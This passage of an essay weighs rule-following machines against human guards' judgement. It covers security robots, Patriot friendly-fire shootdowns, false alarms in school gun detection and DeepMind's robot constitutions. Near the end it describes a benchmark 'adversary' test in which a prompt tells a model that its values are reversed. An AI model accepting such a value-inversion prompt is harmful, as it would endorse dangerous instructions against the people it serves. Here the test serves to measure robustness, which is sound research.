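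In *Killing Made Easy* (2012), the roboticist Noel Sharkey says there are endless circumstances in which lethal force is inappropriate, and mentions children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. People also attribute a more dramatic story to him, in which marines lower their weapons when they see that the insurgents in front of them are carrying a coffin. That story appears neither there nor in his other 2012 article, *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, and should count as unverified.

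The coffin case is invented, but it raises a different point from the case of the girl, because the men carrying the coffin are adult fighters and remain lawful targets. Someone who holds fire does so because he recognises a burial and knows what it means to the people there, much as it would to him. A rule-follower would lack that recognition. It could have a rule about coffins instead, but insurgents could exploit that rule by moving rifles in coffins. Arkin's governor spared the soldiers in the cemetery without recognising a funeral.

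One documented case of restraint counts against the view that guarding needs judgement that rules can't capture. The Los Angeles Times (2006) reported from Ramadi, Iraq, on a Marine named Hub, who was convinced that the men his platoon had been watching were insurgents. He still thought he had been right not to let his Marines shoot, because he had "everything but the concrete evidence". His reading of the situation favoured shooting, and what held him back looks much like a rule about proof.

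### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

Some philosophers think that better drafting cannot solve the problem. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) make two objections to autonomous weapons, one of which is that moral judgement cannot be codified. On this view, somebody with no moral sense could not work out the right thing to do in every case by applying a set of principles. They argue that the kind of machine they have in mind can only apply what somebody has codified, so it cannot reproduce a good soldier's judgement.

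A person can accept this without giving up moral principles. John Stuart Mill believed in a single ultimate principle, the general happiness, but held that nobody could write rules of conduct that need no exceptions. W. D. Ross believed in several basic duties, and thought that when they conflicted, a person could only study the situation until he formed a considered opinion about which mattered more. Even someone who is certain that promises bind has to judge when to break one. Purves and colleagues cite both Mill and Ross.

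They also allow that machines may make fewer factual mistakes than people, for instance about whether a man is holding a rifle or a rake. Their objection concerns moral mistakes, and many errors in ordinary guarding are not of that kind. A guard who knew that the nurse was a nurse would need no moral insight to leave her alone. Their objection applies better to a homeless man asleep in the stairwell of the car park on a freezing night. He is trespassing, the rule covers him, and its author intended it partly to keep people like him out. Many guards would let him stay until morning anyway. That is a clear case of discretion, and a guard could not derive it from even a perfect understanding of the rule's purpose.

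Sharkey makes a narrower argument that depends on no theory of ethics. A computer can carry out any procedure that somebody can specify in enough detail, he says, as a person can follow a knitting pattern. An instruction not to shoot civilians is useless to it without a specification of "civilian", and the law does not supply one. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and the 1977 protocol defines a civilian mainly as somebody who is not a combatant. (He also objects that robots could not recognise surrender, and that it would be unclear who answered for a wrongful shooting.)

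Sharkey finds the same gap in proportionality, the legal requirement that expected harm to civilians not be excessive compared with the military advantage. The easy problem, he says, is choosing the weapon that does the least collateral damage, which software already helped the US military to do. In his example, good software might mean that a strike near a school kills 50 children instead of 200. The hard problem is deciding whether to strike at all, and he knows of no measure that could weigh the children's deaths against the military advantage.

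Arkin's governor fits this description well. People answered the hard problem for it when they set its limits on harm, before anyone knew about the taxi parked beside the convoy. A security robot has a milder version of the same difficulty. Even if a designer makes its warnings politer and shorter, the robot still cannot work out whether a particular person should get one.

### Learning from cases without written rules

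Human guards don't work from a complete set of rules either. They learn to tell apart nurses, thieves and people who have lost their keys from years of seeing them, and most guards could not state the rule they use. If a machine can also learn from cases, the regress of exceptions does not apply to it, because nobody has to write the exceptions.

This is a good reply to the argument from Hart and Fuller, which concerns what people can achieve by drafting. It also weakens the codifiability objection. Even if nobody can write moral judgement down as principles, a program might still exercise it, because a trained model contains a procedure that nobody wrote and nobody could read out as a list. Opponents therefore need the stronger claim that no computation could do what a good guard does. Some of them hold it, usually because they think judgement needs feeling. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in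 *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, call it plausible that robots will lack capacities such as empathy that are indispensable to human moral decisions. But the difficulty of writing rules is not evidence that machines lack these capacities, so that claim needs separate support.

Sharkey's technical claims are also dated. In 2012 he wrote that a robot's sensors might detect that something was a human but not much else, and he suspected that human-level discrimination with adequate common sense might be computationally intractable. That was a fair description of the machines he knew. Unlike those machines, vision-language models can now describe what a person in a picture is doing, but describing a burial correctly is different from knowing how to treat it.

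Learning from past cases runs into a version of the same problem, because the cases do not show which of their features mattered. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law* (2020), a set of teaching notes on Hart and his critics, gives an example. Suppose that every past case under the park rule involved something that normally travels on land, has four wheels and can carry a person. Someone who generalised from those features would miss the point of the rule, banning wheelchairs and letting helicopters land.

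The same could happen in the car park. If a model learns from ten years of footage in which everybody crouching behind a car turned out to be a thief, it will confidently treat the woman in hiding as a thief. Training on more varied examples might prevent this mistake. The reply therefore shows that the argument from rules cannot rule out a learning machine in advance, but it leaves open whether any particular model has learned the purpose or only a surface feature such as the four wheels.

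### Acting for the right reasons

The second objection from Purves and colleagues would hold even if a machine always did the right thing. They imagine a racist who joins the army because a just war will let him kill people of an ethnicity he hates. He obeys the laws of war and kills only enemy soldiers. Most people still feel that something is badly wrong with what he does. A sociopathic soldier is a similar case, except that he kills lawful targets without being moved by any moral reason, good or bad.

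On their account, a machine is like the sociopath because it has no attitudes that could amount to treating something as a reason. They liken a policy of deploying autonomous weapons to choosing to fight wars with large numbers of sociopaths, which is different from an army being unable to screen out every one.

They present this as a strong reason against such weapons, but one that other reasons could outweigh. If machines proved significantly better than soldiers, for instance by making fewer mistakes, deploying them might be right overall. They also accept the odd consequence that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would face an objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary mine, since only the first chooses whom to kill. They still count its ability to spare civilians as a moral improvement.

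The objection assumes that the machine itself is acting. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow defends a related argument, that autonomous weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity, and concedes that its strongest form depends on treating the robot as the one that kills. If the robot is only a commander's means of killing, the reasons to examine are the commander's. A 2016 reply, also titled *Robots and Respect*, disputes that autonomous weapons differ in this way from weapons that people already accept.

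For a security robot with a fixed rule, the second reading seems the natural one. The site manager decided to have people warned after 22:00 in order to protect cars and staff. The loudspeaker has no reasons of its own, but neither does a locked gate, and people don't object to the gate on that ground. The objection gets stronger as the machine makes more of the decision itself. Using a model that learns from cases therefore makes the codifiability objection easier for a designer to answer, but makes this one harder.

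The people affected by these decisions probably care more about the outcome than the motive. A villager whose house a machine spares has no obvious cause to complain that the machine had no reason for sparing it, and he would probably prefer a machine that makes fewer mistakes to a soldier with better motives. Similarly, the collapsed man wants an ambulance much more than he wants the caller to care about him.

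This reply works well against the right-reasons objection where outcomes differ, and Purves and colleagues have already conceded that outcomes can outweigh the objection. It is less convincing where outcomes are equal. A guard who dislikes foreigners might enforce the closing time strictly against them while letting everyone else through. The people he stops are all trespassing, but they would still have a grievance if they learned why he picked them, and not only because he treated the locals better. A machine does not share the guard's motive, though, and someone who minds being stopped for bad reasons might well prefer a machine that has no reasons at all. The objection gives a reason to prefer a conscientious guard to a robot, but no reason to prefer a spiteful guard.

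The reason for a decision also matters because it affects what a guard or robot will do in new cases. A guard who leaves the nurse alone because he can see that she is going home will do the same for a porter or a visiting plumber, while a robot that leaves her alone because her number plate is on a list will do so only if their plates are listed too. Even someone who cares only about outcomes should care about this difference. But a good enough record in new cases would resolve the concern, and we would not need to settle whether the robot has reasons at all.

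### Imperfect rules and imperfect people

The stories about the girl and the coffin come from people who judged well, or at least mercifully. Other soldiers used context to reach a terrible conclusion. The U.S. Naval Academy's *What the Hell Just Happened* describes a woman carrying dishes who walked towards a group of Marine vehicles and did not stop. A sergeant decided that she was a suicide bomber and fired, and the rest of his platoon fired too.

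A rule might not have saved her, because she would also have died if the sergeant had been following an order to shoot anyone who kept approaching. As Arkin argues, a machine with no need to protect itself could have waited longer, but the Marines in the vehicles would still have been at risk if she had been carrying a bomb.

Such errors are common enough that CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation, treats them as a pattern. In an area where coalition forces were attacked every day, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. A sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant just after a firefight. A helicopter crew took aim at a convoy carrying women and children because they thought they were preventing an expected attack. Friendly fire also caused 17% of American casualties during major combat operations in Iraq in 2003. CNA concludes that requiring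 a person to approve each shot will not eliminate the risk to civilians.

Mistaking a sickle for a rifle is an error of perception, and better sensors might prevent it. The helicopter crew's error came from context, which rule-followers lack. The crew's knowledge of the wider situation made an ordinary convoy look like the enemy. A guard who has heard that a gang is stealing cars this week may likewise mistake the nurse looking for her keys for a thief.

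So imperfect rules may do better than imperfect people. Hart and Fuller's examples and the codifiability objection show that rules will fail in some cases where a person of good judgement would succeed, but not whether rules fail more often than real people who are tired or frightened. Comparing the two requires counting the failures on each side and weighting them by seriousness, since a hundred needless warnings to nurses may matter less than one loudspeaker aimed at a woman in hiding.

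CNA's preferred remedy is to have operators make fewer decisions in the heat of the moment by moving some critical tasks earlier in the targeting process. Writing a rule also means deciding early, which works for facts known in advance, such as where the hospital is or when the late shift ends. But a decision made early cannot take account of something that has only just happened, such as a woman running into the car park.

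## The case for machines that watch and people who decide

Somebody watching the car park live could take the woman into account as soon as she ran in. Most operators of security robots now have the machine patrol and detect, while a person on the site or at a distant screen works out what each detection means and how to respond. Supporters of this arrangement can accept both that rules fail in unusual cases and that guards make terrible mistakes, because they expect the machine and the person to catch each other's errors.

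### From alert to response

The Atlanta start-up Undaunted runs four-legged patrol robots at apartment complexes, building sites and car parks. One complex in the Castleberry Hill district has two, one inside the gate and one outside along the perimeter. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *'It was pretty cool'*, a team of people logs in to the cameras at night, checks the alerts, and sends a robot if something looks suspicious.

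The company's founder, Bryan Dinner, told the radio station 97.1 The River that an operator steers the dog to the person in question and talks to them through it. Unlike a recorded warning, the operator can decide what to do next based on the conversation. In Hypepotamus' *Undaunted, A New Startup From The Atlanta Ventures Studio, Takes on Security*, Dinner says the operator may call the police or local staff, or help somebody find the way out of a restricted area.

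IBTimes UK's *New Robotic Security 'Dog' Patrols Atlanta* describes footage of two people who seem to be breaking into cars and run off after a robot dog orders them to get back. According to Dinner's account in Urbanize Atlanta, a robot nicknamed Oppy at another complex followed suspected car thieves and led the police to their hiding place. WSB-TV reported that officers who answered a call about a suspicious person at 3:40 one morning in May 2026 spoke to the operator through the robot. One property manager says occupancy has risen to 99.5% since the dogs arrived. These accounts come from the company and its customers, and none compares the site with a similar one without robots.

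In the trial at the Kuala Lumpur bus terminal, staff are closer at hand. The Straits Times reports that when the robot detects an unattended bag or somebody smoking, it alerts a controller in the control room, who looks at the scene and can speak to passengers through the robot or send the nearest guard. If the alert is about a bag, the guard can ask whose it is. The robot costs about 150,000 ringgit (S$46,900) and carries a first aid kit and a defibrillator, so a guard sent to a collapsed passenger would already have that equipment at the scene.

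Knightscope completed its purchase of Event Risk, a guard company, on 27 February 2026, according to a regulatory filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. Werner, in *Knightscope Is Building an Army*, puts the guard company's size at 400 people. Knightscope had already lost several robot contracts, and Knightscope (2026) gives a commercial reason for the purchase: many large customers want a licensed guarding provider and often disqualify technology-only companies before looking at their bids. That motive makes the purchase weaker evidence that the company has learned something about human judgement. Knightscope also expects the combined business to grow faster than its headcount, which would make each person responsible for more machines.

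### Why divide the work

The case for dividing the work between machines and people is that each does what it is better at. A camera can cover a fence all night without the lapses that boredom causes in people, who are better at working out why somebody is standing beside it. Knightscope's *Why Guards Aren't Enough* says that alerts without context create noise, and that constant patrolling turns up ambiguous situations that rules cannot resolve. Knightscope wants people to verify events and handle the ambiguity. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University who does not sell guard services, likewise told 404 Media that AI cannot handle the ambiguous situations guards face every day, and that it can perform "miserably" outside the range of its training data.

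A remote operator is also in no danger, an advantage that Arkin claimed for robots. ASIS International describes a woman who climbed through a hole in a fence to throw rocks at a patrol robot, tried to push it over, chased it around, and then tried to steal copper cable. Unlike a guard alone with her, the operator watching the video could take his time. He alerted the guards on the site, and she left without the cable.

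The other argument is that somebody should have to answer for the decision. If a loudspeaker drives the woman out of hiding, the manager can blame the vendor's software and the vendor can blame the manager's rule. If an operator chose to speak to her, his employer can identify him and ask why he did it. Diplomats use similar reasoning when they call for human judgement and control over weapons. Knightscope offers customers a single contract and one party accountable for the outcome. That settles whom to sue, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a stricter test, under which responsibility requires a human who understood the system's behaviour and could influence it.

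In theory, the arrangement works very well in the car park. An operator can treat the nurse, the collapsed man and the woman in hiding differently without anyone having to write exceptions for them. But he has to receive an alert about each person and look at it long enough to understand it.

### How many alarms one person gets

A hypothetical example shows how hard that could be. Suppose 5,000 people pass a robot in a night and one is an intruder. The robot's detector catches 95% of intruders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

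On an average night it produces 0.95 correct alarms (95% of one intruder) and 49.99 false ones (1% of the other 4,999 people), or about 51 in all. The share of alarms that are real is

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 49.99) = 1.9%.

The general formula, where p is the share of people who are intruders, s the share of intruders the detector catches and f the share of other people it wrongly flags, is

share of alarms that are real = sp ÷ [sp + f(1 − p)].

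When p is tiny, as it is on most sites, false alarms far outnumber real ones even if f is small. One operator with ten such robots would get about 509 alarms in an eight-hour shift, or one every 57 seconds, and only nine or ten of them would be real.

| Intruders caught | Others wrongly flagged | Alarms per robot | Share that are real | Time between alarms with ten robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 50.9 | 1.9% | 57 seconds |
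| 100% | 1% | 51.0 | 2.0% | 56 seconds |
| 95% | 0.1% | 5.9 | 16% | 8 minutes |

A detector that never misses an intruder hardly changes the operator's night. One that makes a tenth as many false alarms transforms it.

If the operator spends 30 seconds on each of the 509 alarms, they take him a little over four hours. That might be manageable if the alarms were evenly spaced, but twenty can arrive together when a late bus empties. If he spends a minute on each, he can't finish them in the shift. He will also learn quickly that nearly all of them are false. An operator who cancelled every alarm without looking would be right 98% of the time but would let every intruder through.

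These figures suit a bus terminal better than a closed car park, where far fewer people pass. A false-alarm rate of 1% is also optimistic for a site with a closing time. The car-park rule flags everybody present after 22:00, so its false-alarm rate among the nurses is 100%. Ten robots to one operator is a guess, but vendors are aiming for something like it. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported Undaunted's claim that its platform lets a single guard secure ten times the area. The real numbers matter a great deal, and a customer could reasonably ask a vendor for them before signing a contract.

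With ten intruders a night across the ten sites, the detector misses one every second night on average. The operator can't correct these misses the way he can overrule a false alarm, because he gets no alert.

### The crisp packet and the clarinet

School gun detection has the same structure as robot patrols. Software searches camera images for something that looks like a gun, and people check what it finds. Two alerts in late 2025 show how an error can get past the people checking.

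In October, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Omnilert, a system the county uses to search images from about 7,000 cameras, flagged his crisp packet as a possible gun. A company spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that a member of Omnilert's monitoring team looked at the image, agreed that it closely resembled a gun, and forwarded it to the school district within seconds. The district's safety staff then looked at the image and saw that there was no gun.

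They cancelled the alert, which under the district's procedure means that nobody takes any action. But Omnilert had also alerted the school's administrators. The principal did not know about the cancellation, according to the district's first account, and she reported the alert to the school's police officer. He called the local precinct because it was after hours. The Baltimore Banner published the district's timeline:

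- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert sends the alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06: the safety staff review it and cancel it.
- 7:17: the principal reports it to the school's police officer.
- 7:23: police arrive, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

They pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. According to a CNN report carried by KRDO, he told a local station he had wondered whether he was about to die.

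The people in the loop did supply the judgement within two minutes, but it made no difference because the alarm had reached more people than the cancellation had. By the time the alarm reached the armed officers, it had become a report of a man with a weapon rather than a doubtful picture that anyone could inspect, and they had good reason to take it seriously. The company's reviewer failed in a more ordinary way. He looked at the picture after the software had identified a gun in it, and he agreed. Allen, who says police showed him the same image, thought it looked like a bag of chips.

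The second alert came on 9 December at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. A boy walked down a hallway holding a clarinet like a shouldered rifle. He was wearing camouflage and a tactical vest for a themed dress-up day, according to the police report obtained by News 6 (*Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County*, 2025). The school's detection system, ZeroEyes, flagged him, and the school went into lockdown. An officer searched classrooms for a gunman but found none. Dispatchers then told him that, on closer review of the image, the suspected rifle might be a band instrument (Zalaznick, *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun*).

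Under ZeroEyes' procedure, a person at the company's headquarters verifies each image before the alarm goes out. If the staff followed it that day, somebody there mistook the clarinet for a rifle. I find it hard to blame them, because the picture showed a figure in military clothing aiming something long and thin down a school corridor, and missing a real gunman could be disastrous. The reviewer didn't know that it was dress-up day, which every teacher in the building knew.

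This is a serious problem when the person deciding is remote. An operator at headquarters sees roughly the same images as the software and knows little more about the site. He may be much better at interpreting those images, but much of what a guard knows isn't in them. The guard at the hospital remembers the nurse from last night, while an operator watching ten sites probably doesn't.

Officials in both counties said the system had worked as intended. In a sense it had, because the software is supposed to flag anything that resembles a gun and leave the judgement to people. Its makers can therefore count almost any false alarm as a success.

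### Two aircraft over Iraq

The best-documented failures of this kind involve weapons. They happened more than twenty years ago and the software has changed since, but the difficulties the operators had are still familiar.

The American Patriot air-defence system fires only if an operator authorises the shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, such shootings made up 18% of the system's engagements in the campaign.

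On 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification rule used features such as speed, altitude and angle of descent. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the criteria were very broad so that they would cover missiles from all over the world, and the descending jet met them. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, had also failed, and FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was cut off from the wider network.

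The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the accident summary published by the UK Ministry of Defence. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on recognising false alarms. The inquiry thought that if the crew had held off, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was coming at them, and if they had been right, waiting could have killed them.

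After this, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an engineering psychologist who had studied Patriot for the US Army since the late 1970s, reports that units stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until a person made a launcher ready. This was a sensible attempt to put a human back in the loop.

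Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only meant to prepare, but with the batteries in automatic mode, a ready launcher would fire at once. He either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. A missile launched at the false track, and its seeker locked onto a US Navy F-18.

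A man made a decision before that launch, as the safeguard required, but he didn't know that he was deciding to fire. Hawley concludes from cases like this that an automated system run by a badly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one.

The Patriot units also had far more chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft than to engage an enemy missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, counted nine engagements of enemy missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60 Patriot units operating, the board estimated that there were millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to occur. The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success.

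These cases also weaken the hope that a person will be answerable. American investigators found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had followed the rules and were not negligent, and nobody faced discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). After the F-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the army had trained them to do. In both cases, whoever wrote the classification rule or decided how long to train the crews escaped blame. An operator with ten robots and 57 seconds per alarm could easily end up in the tactical director's position, held responsible for a decision that the system had largely made.

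Delay is less dangerous in a car park than at an air-defence battery. An operator who waits two minutes before speaking to a stranger rarely gets anybody killed, and he can use the time to zoom in or send someone to look. But the two jobs are similarly boring. The general who asked for the review of Patriot described the work there as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

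### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents show that people can defer too much to a machine, but we need experiments to measure how often they do. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compares them with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university.

Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, which they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and members of the public in 9.0%.

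Those percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials where the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates rose to 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets therefore followed wrong advice about one time in twelve, even though they could have checked it against the picture.

 

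The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told it had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing, while the young people in the public sample responded about equally to both descriptions. This is encouraging for operator training, but the study could not show that West Point's training caused the difference. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, and the public survey dates from 2022. The study also tested only whether people accept bad advice, not whether they miss something when the machine raises no alert, which is the error that would leave the collapsed man on the tarmac.

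Experience may not be enough to protect operators from an AI's influence. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) measured how much evidence people wanted before they said that something was there. People were cautious on their own but readier to say yes when an AI gave recommendations. Experts were better than novices at telling the cases apart, but their threshold moved just as much. Even an experienced guard may therefore need less convincing when the word "intruder" appears above a clip.

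The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work, and those who liked AI also corrected fewer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes the earlier evidence on the effect of time pressure as mixed.

People also reject correct advice from machines. Kahn and colleagues say the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected its output. In their experiment, participants stuck with a different answer despite correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, though some may simply have been confident in their first answer.

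Which error a security operator makes probably depends on the alarms he gets. If 98% of them are false, he will learn to dismiss them, including the real ones. A gun alert at a school is rare and frightening, so the person who receives it will tend to believe it. None of these experiments gave people 500 alarms a night of which ten were real, so they are only indirect evidence about the operator with ten robots.

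### What might help

One way to reduce over-reliance on the machine is to have people decide before they see its answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that this works. It also reports that AI explanations can make over-reliance worse unless checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A short clip of what set off the alarm is therefore likely to help an operator more than a paragraph on why the software flagged someone as suspicious.

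Deciding first is awkward in a control room, because an operator who sees only flagged clips already knows that the software flagged them. The site would have to mix in unflagged clips. This would add to his workload, but if some of those clips came from events that the software had closed by itself, he would occasionally find a collapsed man whom the software had missed. I know of no other remedy here that addresses misses.

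Baltimore County's answer was to retrain staff every year on the existing procedure. Charles County, also in Maryland, suggests a simpler one. Omnilert's alerts there go only to the security team, which reviews them before involving the police. The district's head of security told The Baltimore Banner that it had had no false positives, though he evidently doesn't count toy weapons, since he also described contacting parents about children who had them. Even so, principals there can't pass on an alert after someone has cancelled it, because they never receive it.

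Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing in July 2003 recommended that crews operate Patriot manually and avoid leaving units isolated. The Defense Science Board also wanted more operator control. Hawley agrees only in part, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step. He puts more weight on training crews with hard cases until they learn when to distrust the system. The Army added cases like the 2003 shootings to its training, but he reports that similar errors still occurred in later tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

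Security companies can more easily send a guard to look. A guard at the bus terminal can ask the man with the bag where he is going, and a guard at the school would have known about dress-up day. This returns the decision to someone with context, but it costs money, and saving on guards was much of the reason for buying the robot. With 51 alarms a night from each robot, the guard would also spend his shift checking false alarms.

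Cutting false alarms before they reach anyone would have the largest effect on the arithmetic. But to stop alarms about people like the nurse, the software would have to do the operator's job of telling her from a thief.

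## The case for models that learn to read a scene

People who favour vision-language models think that software can now begin to do that job. A detector labels the nurse only as "person, 0.875", while a vision-language model can also use the lanyard round her neck, the keys in her hand and her direct path towards one car, even without a rule about lanyards. On this view, the contrast between machines that follow rules and guards who judge situations is disappearing, because a machine can read a policy in ordinary language and weigh features of the scene that the policy doesn't list.

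In 2009 some roboticists explained that they could not build Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into a machine because the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) retell the story in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* and point out that a developer can now put the English into a model's prompt. This answers part of Sharkey's complaint that an instruction about civilians is useless to a computer without a specification of "civilian". A language model has no such specification, but it can apply the word to a picture because its training included a huge number of examples of people using it, though how well it does so has to be tested.

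### From video to a recommended action

Suppose the hospital replaces its closing-time rule with a short written policy. The car park closes at 22:00. The cameras are there to protect people first and cars second. Staff may walk to their cars at any hour. If anybody may be hurt or in danger, the system should alert the operator and keep the loudspeaker silent. A vision-language model could apply this policy as follows:

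1. A program selects frames from the video, perhaps one per second for ten seconds.
2. The model cuts each frame into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, which it processes together with the words of the policy.
3. The model writes a description of the scene, one word or part of a word at a time.
4. It then recommends an action from a list the hospital has approved, such as doing nothing, giving a warning, alerting the operator or calling an ambulance.
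5. An ordinary program carries out the action or shows it to a person for approval.

For the nurse, the model might write that a woman in scrubs has come out of the staff exit holding keys, and recommend doing nothing. For the woman in hiding, it might write that she is crouching behind a blue car without touching it and keeps looking at a man walking along the rows. It would then recommend a silent alert.

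Writing the description could involve something like judgement. No rule required the model to mention the man walking along the rows, but his presence distinguishes this woman from a thief. Making the recommendation could also involve judgement, since the model has to decide whether "in danger" covers somebody who only looks frightened.

The model doesn't have to be sure about her. Let p be the probability that she is hiding from somebody, H the harm of addressing a hidden woman over a loudspeaker, and T the harm of a silent alert if she is really a thief whom a warning would have scared off. The silent alert is better when

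pH > (1 − p)T, which is the same as p > T ÷ (H + T).

If H is 99 times T, a 1% chance that she is hiding is enough. The drafter who repaired the car-park rule in effect did this calculation once for everybody who crouches behind a car. A model could in principle do it for each person and reach a different answer for someone with a crowbar. But the model outputs words rather than values for p, H and T, and its recommendation is not guaranteed to match any such calculation.

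Each step can also go wrong. The selected frames may miss the moment when the man came through the gate, or the description may include things that never happened. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) looked for invented events in descriptions of 27 public recordings from UK police body cameras, totalling 118 minutes. They compared three models from 2026 with their own pipeline, which combines several models. Their pipeline did best on five of six measures, yet 13.6% of the events it reported had no support in the footage, and it attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker. The sample is small and skewed towards severe, heavily publicised incidents, so a fixed camera in a quiet car park may be an easier case. Even there, one invented detail, such as "she tries a door handle", could make the nurse look like a thief, and an operator who read the description instead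 of watching the clip would have no way of noticing the error.

The order of events matters too. A woman who runs in just ahead of a man is in a different situation from a woman who comes in after him. *What's the Catch?* (2026) tested whether people and models notice when frames in a video are out of order. On 72 clips from each dataset, people detected the problem with 75.0% to 91.7% accuracy, and no model got above 70% on any dataset.

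Some relevant facts are not in the video. The reviewer who mistook a clarinet for a rifle at a Florida school did not know it was dress-up day. A school could add that fact to the model's policy in one sentence, which is easier than briefing every reviewer at a distant headquarters, but someone still has to realise in advance that it matters.

In a system such as Frigate, the model also receives only what a detector has already found, so if the detector misses the collapsed man, the model never receives the frames that show him.

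### How to write a robot constitution

The hospital's policy is a small example of what researchers at Google DeepMind call a robot constitution, a set of rules in plain language that a developer puts at the start of a model's prompt. Sermanet and colleagues had a model write most of theirs from pictures of things about to go wrong.

The process began with ordinary pictures from homes and offices. A vision-language model suggested an edit that would make the scene hazardous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the edit. The vision-language model then generated several contexts for the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each. For example, picking up the chainsaw to cut a table leg is reasonable for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table. The model also wrote rules that would stop a robot from following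 the bad instructions, including "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

The researchers also had the model turn injury reports from about 100 American hospitals into written scenarios, such as a 68-year-old woman about to stand on the edge of a chair to reach a shelf. The same method can produce rules from incidents, but the robot constitutions they tested drew only on the pictures.

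This process produces far too many rules, many of them near-duplicates. A merging step checks each rule in turn and adds it to the constitution only if the constitution does not already cover it and it creates no ethical conflict.

The next step is amendment. A language model generates a case in which following a rule would lead to a bad result, rewrites the rule to allow for that case, and repeats this until it finds no more. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which would stop it performing life-saving surgery, so the amended law requires it to minimise harm.

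The drafter did this work by hand on the car-park rule, and the regress of exceptions also appears here. Ten rounds of amendment lengthened one constitution of 128 rules from 12,520 characters to 297,982, roughly the length of a short novel.

### What the constitutions achieved

To test the constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues built a benchmark called ASIMOV. Each question pairs a scene, in pictures or text, with an instruction. The model has to judge whether the instruction is undesirable or, if the model has a constitution, whether the instruction violates it. People labelled 1,140 of the 2,273 instructions in the validation set, and a model's score is the share of its answers that match theirs.

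Each constitution also went through an "adversary" test. The prompt told the model that its sense of good and bad was reversed, but that it must still obey its constitution strictly. These are the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that newer ones have long since replaced:

| Constitution | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Human-written (Asimov's Three Laws) | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
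| Generated (128 rules, amended ten times) | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Most of the improvement from 58.6% to the researchers' headline figure of 84.3% comes from the sabotaged model. In normal use, the generated constitution scored 4.1 points higher than no constitution and 2.6 points higher than Asimov's laws. Part of the 4.1-point gain may come from the change of question, since the researchers acknowledge that asking about desirability is more ambiguous and puts the model without a constitution at a disadvantage. They also compared 339 constitutions, and the best result among so many is usually partly due to luck.

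The short constitutions did surprisingly well. "Theory of Mind: Most Humans", which is 77 characters long, scored 85.0% in normal use, while the 128 rules scored 85.6% before amendment. "Good Person", another short one, reached 88.8% after one amendment, more than the novel-length constitution. Judging by their titles, these are what lawyers call standards rather than rules.

This supports the view that the judgement is in the trained model and long lists of rules add little. The long lists helped when the prompt had corrupted the model's values. A model can apply a rule against leaving a fenced area even if it can't judge what a good person would do. For a hospital, the better reason to write rules down is probably that staff can read and change them, which Sermanet and colleagues also recommend, although a list of 297,982 characters is too long for staff to read.

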